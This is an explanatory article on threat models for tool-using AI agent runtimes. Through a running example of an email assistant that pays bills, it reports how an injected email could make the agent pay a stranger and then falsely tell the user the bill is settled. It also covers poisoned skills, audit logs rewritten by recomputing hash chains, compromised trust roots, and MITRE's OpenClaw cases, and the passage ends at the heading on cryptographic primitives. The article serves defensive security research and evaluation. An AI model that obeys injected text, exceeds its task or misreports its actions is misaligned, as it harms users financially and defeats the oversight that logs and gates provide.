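# Threat models for tool-using AI agent runtimes: what an attacker who controls the inputs can do, and what detection rates leave out

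## What is an agent runtime, and what does a threat model for one say?

An agent runtime is the program around a language model that feeds it text and carries out the tool calls the model outputs. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money. The runtime holds the passwords, runs the tools and returns the results to the model as more text. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as does any assistant connected to a mailbox or a bank account. Some writers call the runtime a harness or a scaffold.

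An agent runtime acts on text, much of which comes from strangers, so its designers have to say what kind of attacker they are defending against. They do this in a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, controls and knows, and which attacks the designers have left out. A claim that a runtime catches 100 per cent of attacks means little unless the reader knows which threat model was used.

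Take an assistant with four tools: it can read its user's email, search the user's documents, send messages and pay bills.

### The agent loop

The user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice that came this week and tell the user's flatmate that it is settled. The runtime first builds a prompt, the whole text that the model will read. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, any earlier conversation and the new request. The runtime sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Here the model requests a tool call to search the mailbox for the plumber's invoice.

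The runtime runs the search, appends the email to the prompt and calls the model again. The second response is a call to search the user's documents for the plumber's original quote, to compare it with the invoice. The runtime appends the quote and calls the model a third time. The third response is a call to pay 240 euros to the account number in the email. The runtime makes the payment and appends the bank's confirmation. The fourth response is a call to message the flatmate. The fifth contains only a sentence telling the user that everything is done, with no tool call, so the loop stops. The one-line request has taken five model calls and four tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

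The plumber's email is still in the prompt when the model produces the payment, and again when it produces the message to the flatmate. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, Anthropic explains that the system prompt, tool definitions, tool inputs and tool outputs all accumulate in the context window, the text the model can take in at once, and that nothing resets between turns. In very long sessions the runtime replaces older material with a summary, but a model writes that summary after reading the same email.

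### One channel for instructions and data

By the third model call, the prompt contains words from the developer, the user, whoever sent the invoice and whoever wrote the quote. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text. Codex labels each message with a role, in order of priority system, developer, user or assistant. The label only indicates how much weight a message should have, and whether the model gives it that weight depends on its training. Nothing in the format stops the model from treating a sentence in an email as a command.

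*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this missing separation. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs the result. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. No equivalent fix exists for the assistant, which has to read the invoice to pay it. Developers can mark untrusted passages, filter out instructions from third parties or train models to rank their sources. Vassilev and colleagues judge that current measures do not protect fully, and suggest that designers build systems assuming that injection remains possible.

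Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might type a message that gets the assistant to print the developer's confidential system prompt. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool, so the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. The user is usually the victim. For example, a stranger's email could make the assistant pay the stranger instead of the user's plumber and then tell the user that the bill is settled.

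In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In one scenario they described, a personal assistant reads emails containing instructions, opens personal data and sends emails accordingly.

An email can do harm without being an injection in this sense. It can state a false account number and contain no instructions, and the assistant may believe it as a hurried person would. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running agents, gives a borderline example in which an agent booking a business trip reads a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs the software library that the post suggests. A filter that looks for commands might miss such a post.

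### The four parts of a threat model

The classic definition of a threat model comes from network security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. The model also names the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rules others out of scope, because an attacker with enough dedication and resources can break nearly every system. The guide's own threat model for the internet assumes that the computers at both ends of a connection have not been compromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the network between them.

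Threat models for agent runtimes often assume that the machine is uncompromised but some of the text it processes is hostile. Yang and colleagues call the attacker behind such text a man-in-the-environment, who leaves the model, the system prompt and the hosting alone and works only through what the agent finds and reads. Encryption and signatures, the usual network remedy, let a computer reject a forged packet, but they do not help against a hostile email that really came from its stated sender.

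A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals into loss of availability (the assistant stops working), loss of integrity (it does something other than its job), loss of privacy, and misuse (someone gets around the system owner's restrictions). Google's *Focus on Agents* lists two main risks for agents, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Both fit the email assistant well, so its threat model can include two goals: making a payment the user did not want, and disclosing a private document to an outsider. Google also counts accidents as rogue actions, such as an agent emailing the wrong Mike. A threat model excludes these because they involve no attacker, and other kinds of testing cover them.

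Capability is what the attacker can reach. The attacker on the email assistant has what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the power to change material that the model will read while it runs. This attacker can email the user and put a file in a folder that the user shares with others, but cannot type into the user's chat, log in to the machine or alter the model. Published threat models differ in how much capability they give the attacker. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, gives the adversary control of any string the runtime processes, including operator prompts. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) lets the adversary choose tool operations and their arguments, but not the identity that the trusted host presents.

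The terms for an attacker's knowledge range from black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system's design, to white-box, where the attacker can read it. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" for full knowledge of a machine-learning system, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Metere uses it for read access to the source code of the runtimes under test, including the gate and its lists of forbidden patterns. An attacker could have either kind of knowledge without the other. We assume that the email assistant's code is public and its weights are not, so the attacker has read every rule the runtime applies but cannot inspect the model.

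The last part of a threat model lists what the designers put out of scope. For the email assistant, this might be theft of the user's password, attacks on the bank itself and attacks by a dishonest administrator. The designers make no claim about an excluded attack, which may still be common or easy. Metere excludes, among other things, read-only exfiltration, which means taking data out without changing the records or files that the detector compares. Applying that exclusion to the email assistant would put much of the second goal, the private document, out of scope before any testing.

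### Gates, logs and rates

A gate is a check in the runtime that allows or blocks a message or action. The assistant could have one gate that screens incoming email before the model reads it, and another that inspects each tool call before the runtime carries it out. Anthropic's kit supports the second kind. Developers can write rules that allow or deny particular tools, and can add hooks, which are short pieces of code that run before a tool call and can stop it.

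A gate can only use the information it receives. In the runtime that *Metis* (2026) describes, that is the tool's name, its input, the rules in force and the session's mode. Such a gate can allow a harmful edit that breaks no rule or block an authorised edit that looks risky. The assistant's payment gate receives an amount and an account number, which don't show whether the user owes anyone 240 euros.

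The audit log is the runtime's record of the actions it approved and carried out. In the plumber's bill example, it should hold one entry for the payment and one for the message to the flatmate. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares such a log with the changes that actually took place and treats any mismatch as a fault, such as a payment missing from the log or a logged payment that never happened.

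Suppose a tester sends 20 emails through the gate that screens incoming mail. Ten contain an injection meant to trigger an unwanted payment, and ten are ordinary.

| | Gate blocked it | Gate let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Ordinary email | 1 (false positive) | 9 (true negatives) | 10 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the attacks counted in the test that the gate caught, here 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent. Precision is the share of blocked emails that were attacks, here 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary emails that the gate blocked, here 1 out of 10, or 10 per cent. With so few emails, all three figures are rough, so careful testers report each with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the result.

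None of these figures is enough on its own. A gate that blocks all 20 emails has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but also a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If the earlier gate, which catches 7 of 10 attacks, guards a mailbox that receives 1,000 ordinary emails and 10 attacks, it still catches 7 attacks but also blocks about 100 ordinary emails, and its precision falls from 87.5 per cent to under 7. Metere's main test uses equal numbers of attacks and legitimate messages, which is sensible for comparing runtimes but does not reflect the mix in a real inbox.

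The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. It can differ from the share of attacks the gate missed. In the table, the gate missed three of the ten attacks, or 30 per cent. If the model ignored one of those three and the other two led to a payment, the attack success rate would be 20 per cent. Papers that present attacks usually report this figure. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite success rates above 80 per cent for a method that plants records in the material an agent retrieves. The rate depends on what the researchers counted as success, so the attacker's goal has to be precise enough for a tester to tell whether the attacker reached it.

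The detection rate also depends on what the tester counts as one attempt. When a gate in Anthropic's kit denies a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach. One malicious email could therefore produce three payment calls, of which the gate blocks two. The gate's detection rate is then 67 per cent if the tester counts calls, but zero if the tester counts emails, because one payment went through.

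The threat model determines which attacks count in the denominators of the detection rate and the attack success rate. The ten attacks in the table were emails because the assistant's attacker can send email. The threat model excludes administrators, so if a dishonest administrator redirected the plumber's payment, the table would not include it and the gate's detection rate would still be 70 per cent.

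## What can an adversary who controls the inputs do?

The attacker in Metere's threat model, from May 2026, controls any string the runtime processes, whether it is a chat message, a passage retrieved from a document, the output of a tool or an operator prompt. The text can imitate the markers that separate one speaker from another in the model's input. It can also contain something shaped like a password or a phone number, or be addressed to the wrong recipient. Metere assumes that the attacker cannot touch the program, its trusted keys or its audit log.

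An attacker who controls the inputs can only supply text. That text cannot move money, for example, unless the model acts on it or another part of the runtime mishandles it, so the damage depends on where the text arrives, how the model responds and which tools the runtime has.

### What each channel gives the attacker

An attacker who controlled the user's chat with the email assistant would not need to hide anything in an email, because a plain request to pay a stranger 240 euros would carry the user's authority. A gate that compares each payment with the request in the chat would allow this one, since the attacker would have written that request. The email assistant's threat model excludes this case by assuming that the attacker cannot type into the user's chat.

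Metere does not define the operator prompt. If it means the developer's standing instructions, controlling it is even more useful to an attacker than controlling the chat, because the model receives those instructions with every request. The attacker could add a rule that invoices need no confirmation, and it would apply to every later invoice. In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) count the system prompt, along with the model's weights and the store of passwords, among the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. By their definition, an attacker who can write the system prompt has already compromised the system. They treat user inputs, outside content and tool outputs as untrusted from the start.

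A retrieved passage is much easier to supply. The attacker puts a file in a folder that the user shares with others, and the assistant reads it if a search turns it up. The attacker therefore has to guess what the user will look for, such as a plumber's quote, but the file stays in the folder until someone removes it, so it can come up again weeks later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise distinguish attacks through a prompt, which last for a session, from attacks planted in a searchable collection, which last as long as the index does.

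Tool output is the fourth channel. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a test suite for attacks on agents, lists it separately from retrieved content because it is often closer to action. The result of a database lookup or a workflow step, for example, may describe what the agent should do next. If the model treats such a result as authoritative, an attacker who controls the result can use it to choose the model's actions. In the email assistant, an attacker who could alter the bank's reply could report that a successful payment had failed, and the assistant might pay twice even though the reply contained no instructions.

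The last two channels overlap. The assistant's mailbox search is a tool, and the email it returns is a stranger's document. The email's sender controls only part of that tool's output and cannot change the bank's reply, while Metere's attacker controls both. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that checks why an agent requests each tool call, classes everything that tools return as observations. Its threat model lets the attacker insert text at any step, or at several. Such an attacker could change both the plumber's invoice and the earlier quote, so that the assistant would find no discrepancy when it compared them.

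### What depends on the model and its tools

For an injected email to cost the user money, the text has to reach the model, the model has to request the payment, and the gate in front of the payment tool has to let it through. Alpay and Alpay put these steps into a formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a defence leaves the attacker's text visible to the model. Let $p_{\text{open}}$ be the probability that the model then does the forbidden thing, and $p_{\text{closed}}$ the probability that it does so when the text is gone and it would have to come up with the idea unaided. The risk of a forbidden request is

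$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}.$$

If a later gate misses at most a fraction $r$ of forbidden requests, the risk that the runtime carries one out is at most $rR$.

Suppose every hostile email reaches the email assistant's model, so $q$ is 1, and the model requests the unwanted payment in 2 cases out of 10. Then $R$ is 20 per cent. If the payment gate misses at most 1 bad request in 10, at most 2 per cent of the emails lead to a payment. An attacker who sends a hundred emails can therefore expect up to two payments. A defence that only adds a warning around the email, telling the model not to trust it, leaves $q$ at 1. It may lower $p_{\text{open}}$, but the user then relies on the model to follow the warning.

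Some current models resist these attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) tested the frontier model gpt-5.6-terra in 43 attack scenarios with no defence in place, and one attack succeeded. A smaller open model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 scenarios and followed it in none. However, Shaw wrote these attacks in advance and warns against treating a low success rate on fixed attacks as robustness. An attack's success also depends a good deal on its wording. He and colleagues give an example of an injection that got past PromptArmor, a defence that screens incoming text. The injection reads like a routine company procedure and contains no obvious attempt to override earlier instructions.

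Metere argues that a model's safety training is not a security boundary, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still obey that attack when it reads it. Metere's tests do not establish this because they left out the agent loop, and Shaw's results show that at least some models also refuse to follow attacks they read. It is still sensible not to rely on safety training as a boundary, because the designer of a runtime does not control $p_{\text{open}}$, which can change with the next model or the attacker's next attempt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

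Some attacks, such as an invoice with a false account number, need no compliance in this sense. Others act directly on the runtime, so they can succeed even if the model refuses every injection. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects language models to chat services. While building it, Metere found that specially formatted text could create what looked like an extra entry in the audit log, and fixed the bug before publication.

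The agent's tools limit the harm an attacker can do. If the email assistant could only read and answer, an injection could do little more than mislead the user. With the message tool, an injection can make the assistant send a private document to an outsider, and with the payment tool, it can make the assistant lose money. Combinations of tools also matter. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), whose *ToolGuardian* system vets tools and authorises their use, point out that network access is reasonable for a weather query but dangerous once the agent has read sensitive files. Similarly, the document search and the message tool each look harmless in a list of permissions, but together they make a leak possible.

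Attacks also differ in whether they need a tool that the user's task doesn't. He et al. call an attack control-flow-based if it does. If the user asks for a summary of today's email and an injection triggers a payment, the runtime could have prevented it by withholding the payment tool during that task. They call an attack data-flow-based if it only changes the arguments of a call that the task requires anyway. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, the payment tool has to be available, and the attacker only needs to change the account number. He et al. consider these attacks harder to defend against because limiting the tools no longer helps.

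The plumber's bill may also fall under one of the exclusions in He et al.'s threat model. They make no claim about cases in which the user hands a decision over entirely to content that an attacker can change, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list in a shared file. A user who says "pay the invoice that came this week" has arguably let the email determine where the money goes. If so, a fake invoice falls outside the threat model. An email that also made the assistant delete messages would fall inside it, because the user never handed over that decision.

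### Five attackers compared

These works give their attackers quite different powers.

| Work | What the attacker controls | The user's request | What counts against the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | Any string the runtime processes, including operator prompts | May be hostile | Actions and the audit log disagree in one of four ways |
| Alpay and Alpay | Retrieved content and tool outputs | Trusted | The model reveals a planted secret, outputs an override marker or selects a forbidden action |
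| He and colleagues | Tool outputs, at any step | Trusted | The agent's tool calls achieve the attacker's task |
| Shaw | Text in emails, files, attachments and database cells | Trusted | A tool call runs with arguments that serve the attacker |
| Ravindran and Deochake | The code of one or more tools | Not listed among the attacker's powers | A tool steals data, makes unintended changes or exhausts resources |

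Ravindran and Deochake's attacker supplies the tool, while the others supply text. The tool may work as advertised but also do something else. For example, a payment tool could pay the plumber and return a normal confirmation while secretly copying the user's bank details to a stranger. A filter on incoming text would not catch this. Prompt injection counts in this threat model only if it leads to unsafe behaviour by an external tool, so an email that only made the assistant give a wrong answer would not count. Shaw instead assumes that every tool works correctly and the attacker can supply only text. Shaw also leaves out direct injection by the user, poisoned tool descriptions, attacks that pass between agents or persist in memory from one session to the next, and instructions hidden in images or other media.

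Even the same author can assume different attackers in different papers. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, dated sixteen days after the paper in the table, Metere considers three more specific adversaries. The first publishes a malicious skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. The second plants text in a document that a harmless skill fetches. The third is the agent itself, when an error or hostile input leads it to write a harmful skill and then use it. Metere notes that this agent is not malicious in the usual sense, but the effect on the runtime is the same.

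Detection and success rates from different rows of the table can't be compared directly, because each row defines the attacker differently and so includes different attacks in the denominator. Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 100 attacks, 80 in emails and 20 typed into the user's own chat, and the gate stops 72 of the emails and none of the chat messages. The detection rate is 72 per cent under Metere's definition of the attacker, which counts all 100 attacks, and 90 per cent under Shaw's, which counts only the 80 emails.

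Trusting the paper with the most powerful attacker would not correct for this, because a measured rate describes only the attacks in the sample, which may be much narrower than the stated threat model. Metere's attacker can use any channel, but the test samples were prepared chat messages on their way out to Discord or Telegram. Unlike a measured rate, a proof that a gate stops every possible string would also apply to emails, provided that both papers defined success the same way.

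The papers also count success at different points. Alpay and Alpay record a violation when the model's response contains the name of a forbidden action, whether or not a runtime would have carried it out. Shaw counts an attack as successful only if a call ran with the attacker's choice of recipient or data in its arguments. If the email assistant's model requests a payment to a stranger and the gate blocks it, the attack counts as a success under Alpay and Alpay's definition but not under Shaw's.

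Shaw audited a benchmark whose scoring software counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's task needed the same tool. That rule gave an attack success rate of 21.7 per cent on 258 recorded attack runs, while a rule that also checked the tool's arguments gave 1.2 per cent on the same runs. The software also counted 39 of the benchmark's 43 attack texts as attempts even though they never reached the agent. Two papers with identical threat models could therefore report numbers that measure different things.

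Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. He et al. ran their own defence and 13 others on the same two benchmarks, so readers can at least tell which did better against those attacks.

### What Metere leaves out

The first five exclusions in the table below are from Metere's threat model, and the last three are from the paper's introduction. The examples apply them to the email assistant.

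| Excluded attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Read-only exfiltration that leaves no mismatch with the log | The contents of a private contract leave by a route that changes no record |
| Time-of-check to time-of-use races on the data | Someone changes a file between the check and its use |
| Collusion by an operator with full access to the data | An administrator redirects a payment and logs it correctly |
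| Timing side channels | An observer infers something about a document from how long the assistant takes |
| Direct attacks on cryptography | An attacker breaks the algorithm behind a signature |
| Exfiltration by paraphrase | The assistant describes the contract to an outsider in new words |
| Actions that do not match the user's intent | The assistant pays a convincing fake invoice |
| Indirect injection through ungated tool outputs | An email with hidden instructions goes from the mailbox search to the model with no check on the way |

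Metere credits the threat model's list to section 5.4 of *enclawed*. The companion paper *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* has a section 5.4 with similar contents. It covers read-only exfiltration, races and something close to collusion, but not timing or cryptography.

Metere leaves races, collusion, timing and cryptography to other controls, such as isolating processes, keeping the log on storage that nobody can overwrite and dividing duties among staff. The three exclusions described in the introduction are left to future work, but they cover much of what an attacker who controls only text would try. The scanner in *enclawed* looks for known patterns such as card numbers and passwords, and Metere acknowledges that it cannot recognise paraphrased sensitive content. The exclusion of intent matters even more for the plumber's bill. If the assistant requests a payment to the stranger, the gate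 approves it, the bank makes it and the log records it, the log matches what happened. Metere's check for mismatches therefore finds nothing, although the user has lost 240 euros.

The last exclusion seems to conflict with the attacker's stated powers, because Metere gives the adversary control of tool outputs but leaves injection through ungated tool outputs for later. *enclawed* includes functions that clean text from chats, documents and tools before it enters the prompt, which removes some common tricks but is not presented as a complete defence. "Ungated" may refer to tool output that skips this cleaning and goes straight to the model, in which case the claim still covers tools whose output is cleaned. A designer would then need to know which tools' output is cleaned, and Metere gives no list.

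The plumber's email reaches the email assistant's model as the output of the mailbox search. If that output is ungated, the paper's claim does not cover the main attack on the assistant, an injected email from a stranger, even though the attacker is able to send one. Metere also writes that real incidents come from indirect injection and names tool output as one of the routes, so the claim may leave out some of the attacks that users are most likely to meet.

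Metere expects the results to hold for a runtime driven by an injected model, but leaves the experiment to future work. The gates inspect text and actions regardless of where they came from, so a model that has read a hostile email still has to send its payment request through the same gate as any other request. This makes the expectation plausible for a request that looks wrong on its face, such as a message containing a password, but less so for the payment to the stranger, which looks like any other bill payment.

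## What is the adversary assumed unable to touch, and do the assumptions hold?

The attacker in Metere's threat model can supply any text but cannot compromise four parts of the system. These are the host process (the running program that contains the gates), the trust root (the keys that decide which add-on modules load), the audit log files, and the cryptographic primitives (the basic algorithms for hashing, signing and encrypting). Metere relies on controls outside the runtime to protect them: process isolation, write-once storage, and cryptographic software validated to a US government standard.

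Metere's detection rate excludes attacks that compromise any of the four, so a runtime could miss all of them and still score 100 per cent.

### The host process

Metere's design runs the gates, the code that writes the audit log, and the check that compares the log with what actually changed as part of the runtime. An attacker who can run code in the runtime can skip the payment gate, pay a stranger 240 euros and add a log entry that looks like any other. The log then agrees with the bank's records, so the check finds no mismatch.

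The outside control here is process isolation, in which the operating system stops one program from reading or changing another's memory. Operators often strengthen it by giving the runtime its own user account or running it in a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine. Isolation protects the runtime from other programs, but protects it much less from code that the runtime loads or starts.

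*enclawed* has a network guard that addresses part of this gap by checking outgoing connections against a list of permitted destinations. The guard replaces two functions in JavaScript, the language the runtime uses. One handles web requests and the other opens network connections of any kind, so an add-on that avoids the first still meets the second. Metere lists three things that the guard does not cover:

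- Native modules, which are compiled code, can call the operating system directly, below the level at which the guard works.
- Child processes are separate programs that the runtime starts, and their connections do not pass through the guard.
- Shared memory lets programs on the same machine exchange data without opening a connection.

Metere calls the guard insufficient on its own for accreditation and tells organisations that handle classified data to add network controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel controls can cover every program on the machine, so they would still apply if data moved through shared memory to another program and that program tried to send it out over the network.

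How much these gaps matter depends on the agent's tools. None of the email assistant's four tools starts another program, so an attacker would first need to find a bug in the runtime. An agent with a tool for running commands can start a program whenever the model calls that tool, so an injection can lead to control of the host without any bug.

OpenClaw, the open-source runtime that Metere modified, gives its agents such a tool. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February.

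| Case | Starting point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed interfaces, 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet | Passwords for connected services, and full control inside a container |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | A skill in OpenClaw's public registry | Any code the attacker chooses runs on the user's machine |
| Malicious link, 1 February | One click on a link | Full control of the host |
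| Malicious web page, 3 February | A page that the agent reads | Lasting remote control of the agent |

The link attack took milliseconds and exploited weaknesses in OpenClaw's server. It let an attacker turn off the step where users confirm actions, then run commands directly on the host. Developers can fix weaknesses like these with an update, and a threat model that assumes an intact host in effect assumes that they have done so.

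The web-page attack is harder to reconcile with Metere's threat model. The attacker started with only a page of text, which Metere's adversary may also supply. The model then called a tool that ran code, and that code planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker had gone from controlling the inputs to controlling the runtime's behaviour, which Metere's threat model treats as a separate power that the adversary lacks. Researchers demonstrated this on OpenClaw, not on *enclawed*, and *enclawed*'s text-cleaning functions might have stopped it. Even so, a designer can't assume that an attacker who starts with text will never gain that control.

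Isolation did limit the damage in the case of the exposed interfaces. The researcher gained full control of a container, but MITRE does not report an escape to the host. The researcher could still read the passwords for the connected services. If the same thing happened to the email assistant, the rest of the user's computer might be safe, but the attacker could log in to the mailbox from anywhere.

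All four cases came from security researchers, so they show what was possible rather than how often criminals did it. But MITRE classifies two of the techniques involved, compromise through add-on software and data theft through an agent's tools, as already used in real attacks.

### OpenClaw's security policy

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also assumes a trusted host. It describes each gateway, the program that connects chat services to agents, as serving one operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can change the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways and ideally separate machines.

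OpenClaw's developers do not trust the model. They expect someone to manipulate it and rely on other boundaries to contain the result, including authentication, the policy on which tools an agent may use, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands). They close a report about prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past one of these boundaries. An earlier version of OpenClaw's policy excluded prompt injection reports altogether.

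This line makes sense because any agent that reads outside content may follow instructions in it, so one more example of a misled model gives the developers little to repair. They can fix a faulty login check or a hole in the sandbox. The project also pays no bounties and has to sort through many weak reports. On its security programme page, OpenClaw attributes its strict reporting rules to scanners and AI tools that flag theoretical problems.

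Some serious injection attacks still count as vulnerabilities. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let a model under prompt injection change settings reserved for the operator, including the sandbox policy, the plugins in use and the gateway's authentication. The developers accepted it because the model had crossed a boundary, rated it medium and extended the list of settings that the model could not change. A related entry in OSV (2026), published in May, is rated high. This time the developers changed the guard to reject configuration changes by default, which protects settings that nobody thought to list.

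The main argument against the line is that an attack can't count as crossing a boundary that is switched off. Sandboxing is optional, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, and without it commands normally run on the host. According to the trust-model page, they run there without approval prompts by default, and this is intentional. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excludes reports whose only claim is that a command ran on the host while the sandbox was off. An injection could therefore take over a user's machine under the default settings without counting as a vulnerability.

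OpenClaw's policy also treats the ordinary files that hold an agent's long-term memory as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them is already a trusted operator. But an agent can write to its own memory after reading a hostile page, so a stranger's text can end up in a file that the policy treats as the operator's own. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored material from web pages, users and skills in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each.

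Suppose someone built the email assistant on OpenClaw and allowed it to use the payment tool. An injected email that made it pay a stranger would not cross any boundary, because the tool policy permits payments. The developers would probably close a report of the attack, even though the user lost 240 euros.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates direct prompt injection a critical risk with the highest priority for action. OpenClaw's developers also advise users who connect a mailbox to have a separate agent with restricted tools read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent. This makes it harder for an email to trigger a payment directly, but a false account number could still reach the main agent in the summary.

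Users may have trouble working out which protections they have, because the project's pages conflict. According to the security programme page, "Nothing is out of scope" and OpenClaw denies unlisted commands by default, asking the user for approval. The scope statement may refer to the programme's reviews rather than to individual reports, for which the threat-model page names the policy file as the authority. The conflict over commands remains, so users have to check the settings of their installed version.

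The line is a defensible way to sort bug reports. It is less useful for judging whether a default installation is safe, because the list of accepted vulnerabilities leaves out attacks that succeed when every setting works as intended.

### The trust root and malicious modules

The trust root in *enclawed* is a list of public keys belonging to people who may approve modules. An approver signs a module with a private key, and the runtime checks the signature against the list before loading the module. If an attacker can add a key to the list or steal an approver's private key, the runtime will accept a malicious module as genuine. The module then runs inside the host process, where it can interfere with the gates and the log.

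Metere does not say which of the three outside controls protects the trust root. Process isolation can stop other programs from changing the list in memory, and sound cryptography makes signatures hard to forge, but neither protects an approver's private key on a stolen laptop.

Whether the trust root is safe from an attacker also depends on the runtime's settings. In strict mode, *enclawed* rejects unsigned modules and locks the trust root after startup. The default mode does not enforce the assumption that an attacker cannot touch the trust root, because it loads unsigned modules with a warning and lets code change the trust root while the program runs. Metere's tests called the module check in strict mode, so they do not show how the default mode would treat a malicious module.

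Strict mode also makes many add-ons harder to use. Metere counts 28 signed add-ons and 96 unsigned ones, including the cloud chat services and model providers. To use an unsigned add-on, an operator has to arrange for a trusted signature or switch to the default mode. Some operators will presumably switch because it is easier.

A valid signature shows that someone approved the module and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the module is safe. Strict mode therefore also requires any module that uses the network to have a verification level of at least "tested" and to list the hosts it will contact. The network guard then limits the module to those hosts, subject to the gaps described above.

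OpenClaw trusts its add-ons much more. Its plugins run inside the gateway process and count as trusted code, as GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) records. Security therefore depends on controlling which plugins load, and that control has failed at least once. CERT.hr (2026), Croatia's computer emergency response team, lists a flaw in versions before 2026.4.10 that let a malicious plugin in the agent's workspace bypass the checks on what loads during setup. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

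Skills pose a similar risk even though they may consist largely of written instructions. MITRE investigated a poisoned skill that contained a hidden prompt and, when run, let the attacker execute code on the user's system. MITRE points out that such a skill can instruct the agent to do the damage, so it does not need to break into the system. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look more trustworthy than it was. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour but does not establish how many came from real users.

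ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, requires anyone publishing a skill to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old, and it scans each skill for known patterns of abuse. It can also check skills with a language model and with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that new forms of disguise can get past the pattern scan and that the other two checks work only if an operator has set them up. An installed skill runs with the agent's own privileges, without a sandbox. The developers rate malicious skills as a critical risk and list sandboxing them among their most urgent recommendations.

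If the email assistant had the same design, a user who installed a skill for reading invoices would give the skill's publisher access to the mailbox and the payment tool.

### The audit-log files

A detector that compares the log with actual changes needs a log that nobody has altered. An attacker who can edit the log could delete the entry for a genuine payment to make it look unauthorised. Adding an entry for a payment that bypassed the gate would be more useful to the attacker, because the log would then match the actual changes.

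*enclawed* makes simple edits visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and the SHA-256 algorithm produces a different one, for practical purposes, whenever the data changes. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry in the log, its hash is

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i),$$

where the two bars mean that the runtime joins the previous hash to the new entry before computing the result. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. If someone changes the amount in entry 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 301.

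However, the calculation uses no secret key, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can change entry 300 and recompute its hash and every later one. In a log of 500 entries, an ordinary computer can recompute those 201 hashes in a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again, but the history it records is false. Metere's attacker has read the source code, so they already know the format. Only the assumption that the attacker cannot write to the log files rules out this attack.

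Metere's outside control is write-once storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. *enclawed* does not provide this storage, so the organisation that runs the software has to send the log there. It has to do so promptly, because an attacker can still alter entries that exist only on the host. A cheaper precaution is to copy the latest hash to another machine at regular intervals. An auditor can then tell if someone has rewritten entries up to that point, but cannot recover the originals from the hash.

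File permissions matter especially if the agent has a tool for editing files. If that tool runs under the same user account as the runtime, an injected instruction may be able to change the log directly. The email assistant has no such tool, so its attacker would need another way to change the log.

An attacker who controls the host process can make the runtime write false log entries, which write-once storage will then preserve along with the true ones. Assuming that the attacker can't tamper with the log is therefore of little use without also assuming that the attacker can't control the host.

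The commercial version of Metere's software adds an external witness that signs a record of every gate decision. Anyone with the witness's public key can check these records, and an attacker who rewrote the log would also need the private key to forge them. Metere does not publish the internal design. If the witness receives only what the runtime sends, a compromised runtime could obtain a valid signature on a false payment record. If the witness also gets the bank's records independently, it could detect the mismatch.

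### The cryptographic primitives

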